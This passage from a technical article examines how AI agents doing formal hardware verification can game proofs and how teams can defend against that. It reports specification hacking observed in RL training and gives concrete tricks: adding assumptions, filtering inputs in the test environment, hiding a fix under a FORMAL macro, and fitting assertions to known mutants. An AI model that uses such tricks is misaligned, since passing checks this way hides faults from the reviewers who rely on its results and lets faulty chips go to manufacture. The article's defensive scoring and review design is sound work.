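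Huang and colleagues didn't test what happens without the zero-reward rules, so the paper doesn't show how often the models would have used `assume`. They also warn that a finite set of wrong results can miss gaps in a specification.

Tan's (2026) MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, provides clear evidence that models exploit such gaps. In this work, the specification was fixed and the model wrote the program. Training on Dafny tasks raised the verified reward from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of this gain came from what Tan calls specification hacking, where the models exploited weak specifications instead of implementing the intended solutions.

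Tan then removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its work over several turns. The pass rate on the refined tasks rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Because both the tasks and the training changed, the gap between the earlier 58.1% and this 31.1% doesn't measure how much of the earlier result was hacking.

This evidence is about models that exploited the specifications they received, not models that edited constraints. It also concerns training, whereas Infineon's agents use ready-made models in a loop. Such a loop still selects for whatever passes. If the agent tries A1 before repairing the RTL and the loop stops at the first passing result, the agent never tries the correct repair.

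### Why banning assume statements is not enough

The simplest safeguard is a script that rejects any edit containing the word `assume`. It fails because constraints take many other forms. On the faulty queue, an agent can make P2 pass by tying `push` to 0, holding the reset active, using `restrict`, or stopping the search after cycle 4. It can also filter the input where the test environment connects the queue:

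```systemverilog
queue dut (.clk(clk), .rst(rst), .pop(pop),
           .push(push && (dut.count != 4 || pop)));
```

The expression after `.push` is the check that the designer forgot. Adding it to the queue would correctly repair the fault, but adding it to the test environment hides the fault, because the manufactured chip doesn't include the test environment's filter. A script can't identify a repair from the text of an edit alone, so the rule has to depend on which file the edit changes.

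It is safer to list what the agent may change and make everything else read-only. For a repair task, the list contains only the design's RTL files. The agent cannot edit the assertions, assumptions, test environment, parameters, reset settings, tool scripts or the program that computes the score.

Even the RTL files leave some openings. They can contain `assume` statements of their own, so the search for that word is still worth running there. They can also contain code that only the formal tool reads. If the project defines a macro called `FORMAL` for its proofs, an agent could write this:

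```systemverilog
`ifdef FORMAL
  wire do_push = push && (count != 4 || pop);
`else
  wire do_push = push;
`endif
```

The tool proves all four assertions about the repaired version, but the faulty version goes to the factory. Running the proof on the same preprocessed code that goes to manufacture prevents this mismatch. Projects that keep their assertions under the same macro must first move them to separate files.

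### What a full freeze costs

Read-only constraints cause a different problem when an assumption really is missing. In the version of the queue whose specification forbids the sender to push when the queue is full, P2 fails until somebody adds A1. An agent that can change only the RTL has to build a check that the specification doesn't require. The extra logic takes up space on the chip and changes what happens if the sender breaks the rule. In Nvidia's FIFO, the same restriction would give an agent a reason to redesign a block that was already correct.

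Missing assumptions are common, so an agent that cannot add constraints itself needs a way to request them. It could submit the proposed assumption with the counterexample, the specification clause that supports it, and a list of the covers it would make unreachable. The assertion would keep failing until a reviewer decides, and an accepted request would become the first entry in the assumption's review record.

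For A1 under the original specification, the agent would have no clause to cite. It might cite an unrelated one or give a general reason, such as that a sensible sender avoids overflow. A script can check that the clause exists, but a person has to read it to tell whether it supports the assumption. In the session that Cohen and Chibani published, though, the user approved two fairness constraints that contradicted each other.

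The number of requests matters too. The agents of Viswambharan and colleagues faced 57 failures on seven small designs. If half of those failures had led to requests, a reviewer would have had about 28 to review, and would probably have read the last ones less carefully than the first.

Human involvement also doesn't guarantee that anybody looks for over-constraint, because an engineer who wants to see 100% proven has the same incentive as the agent. In *Saarthi for AGI*, engineers gave the agents targeted guidance on six designs with three models each. The proven share and the coverage rose in all 18 cases, and on two designs the proven share reached 100% with every model. The rise in coverage is encouraging, but Kumar and colleagues don't separate the effect of corrected assertions from that of added assumptions.

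The scoring must also give credit for correct requests to add an assumption. If only proven assertions count, an agent that correctly reports a missing assumption scores zero, while one that makes an unnecessary RTL change gets full marks. Before giving an agent real work, a team can test whether it distinguishes RTL faults from missing assumptions. In half of the test cases, an engineer inserts a fault into the RTL and leaves the constraints correct. In the other half, the engineer leaves the RTL correct and removes an assumption that the proof needs. The team then counts how often the agent requests an assumption that would hide a fault, and how often it changes correct RTL. The first mistake is usually worse, and a single accuracy figure would not show how often it happens.

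### A final run with the reviewer's files

An agent may have good reasons to add constraints while it works, for example to shorten a search for bugs. The team can allow this if it judges the design by a separate run, in which a script takes only the RTL from the agent and everything else from a copy that the reviewer controls.

A second run, using the original RTL with the agent's assertions and constraints, helps to interpret the result. The original queue is known to overflow, so P2 should still fail.

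| What the agent changed | P2: new RTL, reviewer's files | P2: original RTL, agent's files |
|---|---|---|
| Added the check for full to the RTL | passes | fails |
| Added A1 | fails | passes |
| Filtered `push` in the test environment | fails | passes |
| Added the check and A1 | passes | passes |
| Set `do_push` to 0 | passes | fails |

A pass in the last column means the agent's files can no longer expose the original fault. In the fourth row, the repair is good and the reviewer can discard A1. The last row has the same results as the first, so these two runs can't detect a repair that makes the queue useless.

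The final run is reliable only if the reviewer's files are correct. If they already contain A1, the faulty queue passes without any change by the agent. The run may also fail to finish without the extra facts the agent used to help the solver. The reviewer can accept those facts as helper assertions if the tool proves them under the reviewer's constraints.

### Covers and mutants in the score

Required covers detect the useless queue. The reviewer writes them from the specification and gives no credit for any proof until the tool reaches every cover. If `do_push` is 0, the queue never fills, so C1 is unreachable. A1 makes C2, the push into a full queue, unreachable.

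C3 is harder to get around because it also requires the count to stay at 4 after that push. The faulty queue never produces this result, and an assumption can't add a run that the design doesn't have, so C3 stays unreachable until the RTL changes. C3 protects less well against a fault that appears only some of the time. If the queue mishandled a push when full only after a second reset, C3 would succeed on a run with one reset, and an assumption could still remove the runs that fail.

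Mutants test whether the assertions and constraints together can still catch faults, but how they count toward the score matters. Suppose half of the score is the share of assertions proven on the agent's design, and the other half is the share of mutants caught. The four mutants are variants of an earlier, correct version of the queue: one doesn't check for full, one doesn't check for empty, one adds 2 on a push, and one ignores pushes.

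| Change to the faulty queue | Assertions proven | Mutants caught | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.75 |
| A1 added | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.875 |
| check added, simultaneous pop forgotten | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.875 |
| check for full added correctly | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 |

A1 causes a previously caught mutant to be missed, but it still raises the total score because the two newly proven assertions add more than the missed mutant subtracts. It also scores as much as a genuine but incomplete repair. SpecRL avoids this trade-off by giving forbidden changes a score of zero. If missing any previously caught mutant sets the score to zero, A1 becomes the worst choice in the table and the incomplete repair keeps its 0.875. A legitimate assumption can also cause a caught mutant to be missed, so the reviewer has to recalculate the baseline after approving it.

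If the agent also writes assertions, it shouldn't see the mutants used for the final score. An agent that knows about the mutant in which a push adds 2 could write an assertion that the count never rises by exactly 2, which catches that mutant but would miss a push that adds 3. Showing surviving mutants to the model, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues do, is useful during development, but the final score should then use a different set.

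Undisclosed mutants also become less useful as the agent is repeatedly scored against them. The agent learns from each score whether its last edit caught another mutant, and after enough submissions it can fit its assertions to a list it has never seen. The team can limit the number of scored submissions or generate new mutants for the final submission. New mutants require more proofs, and someone has to check which of them are equivalent to the original design.
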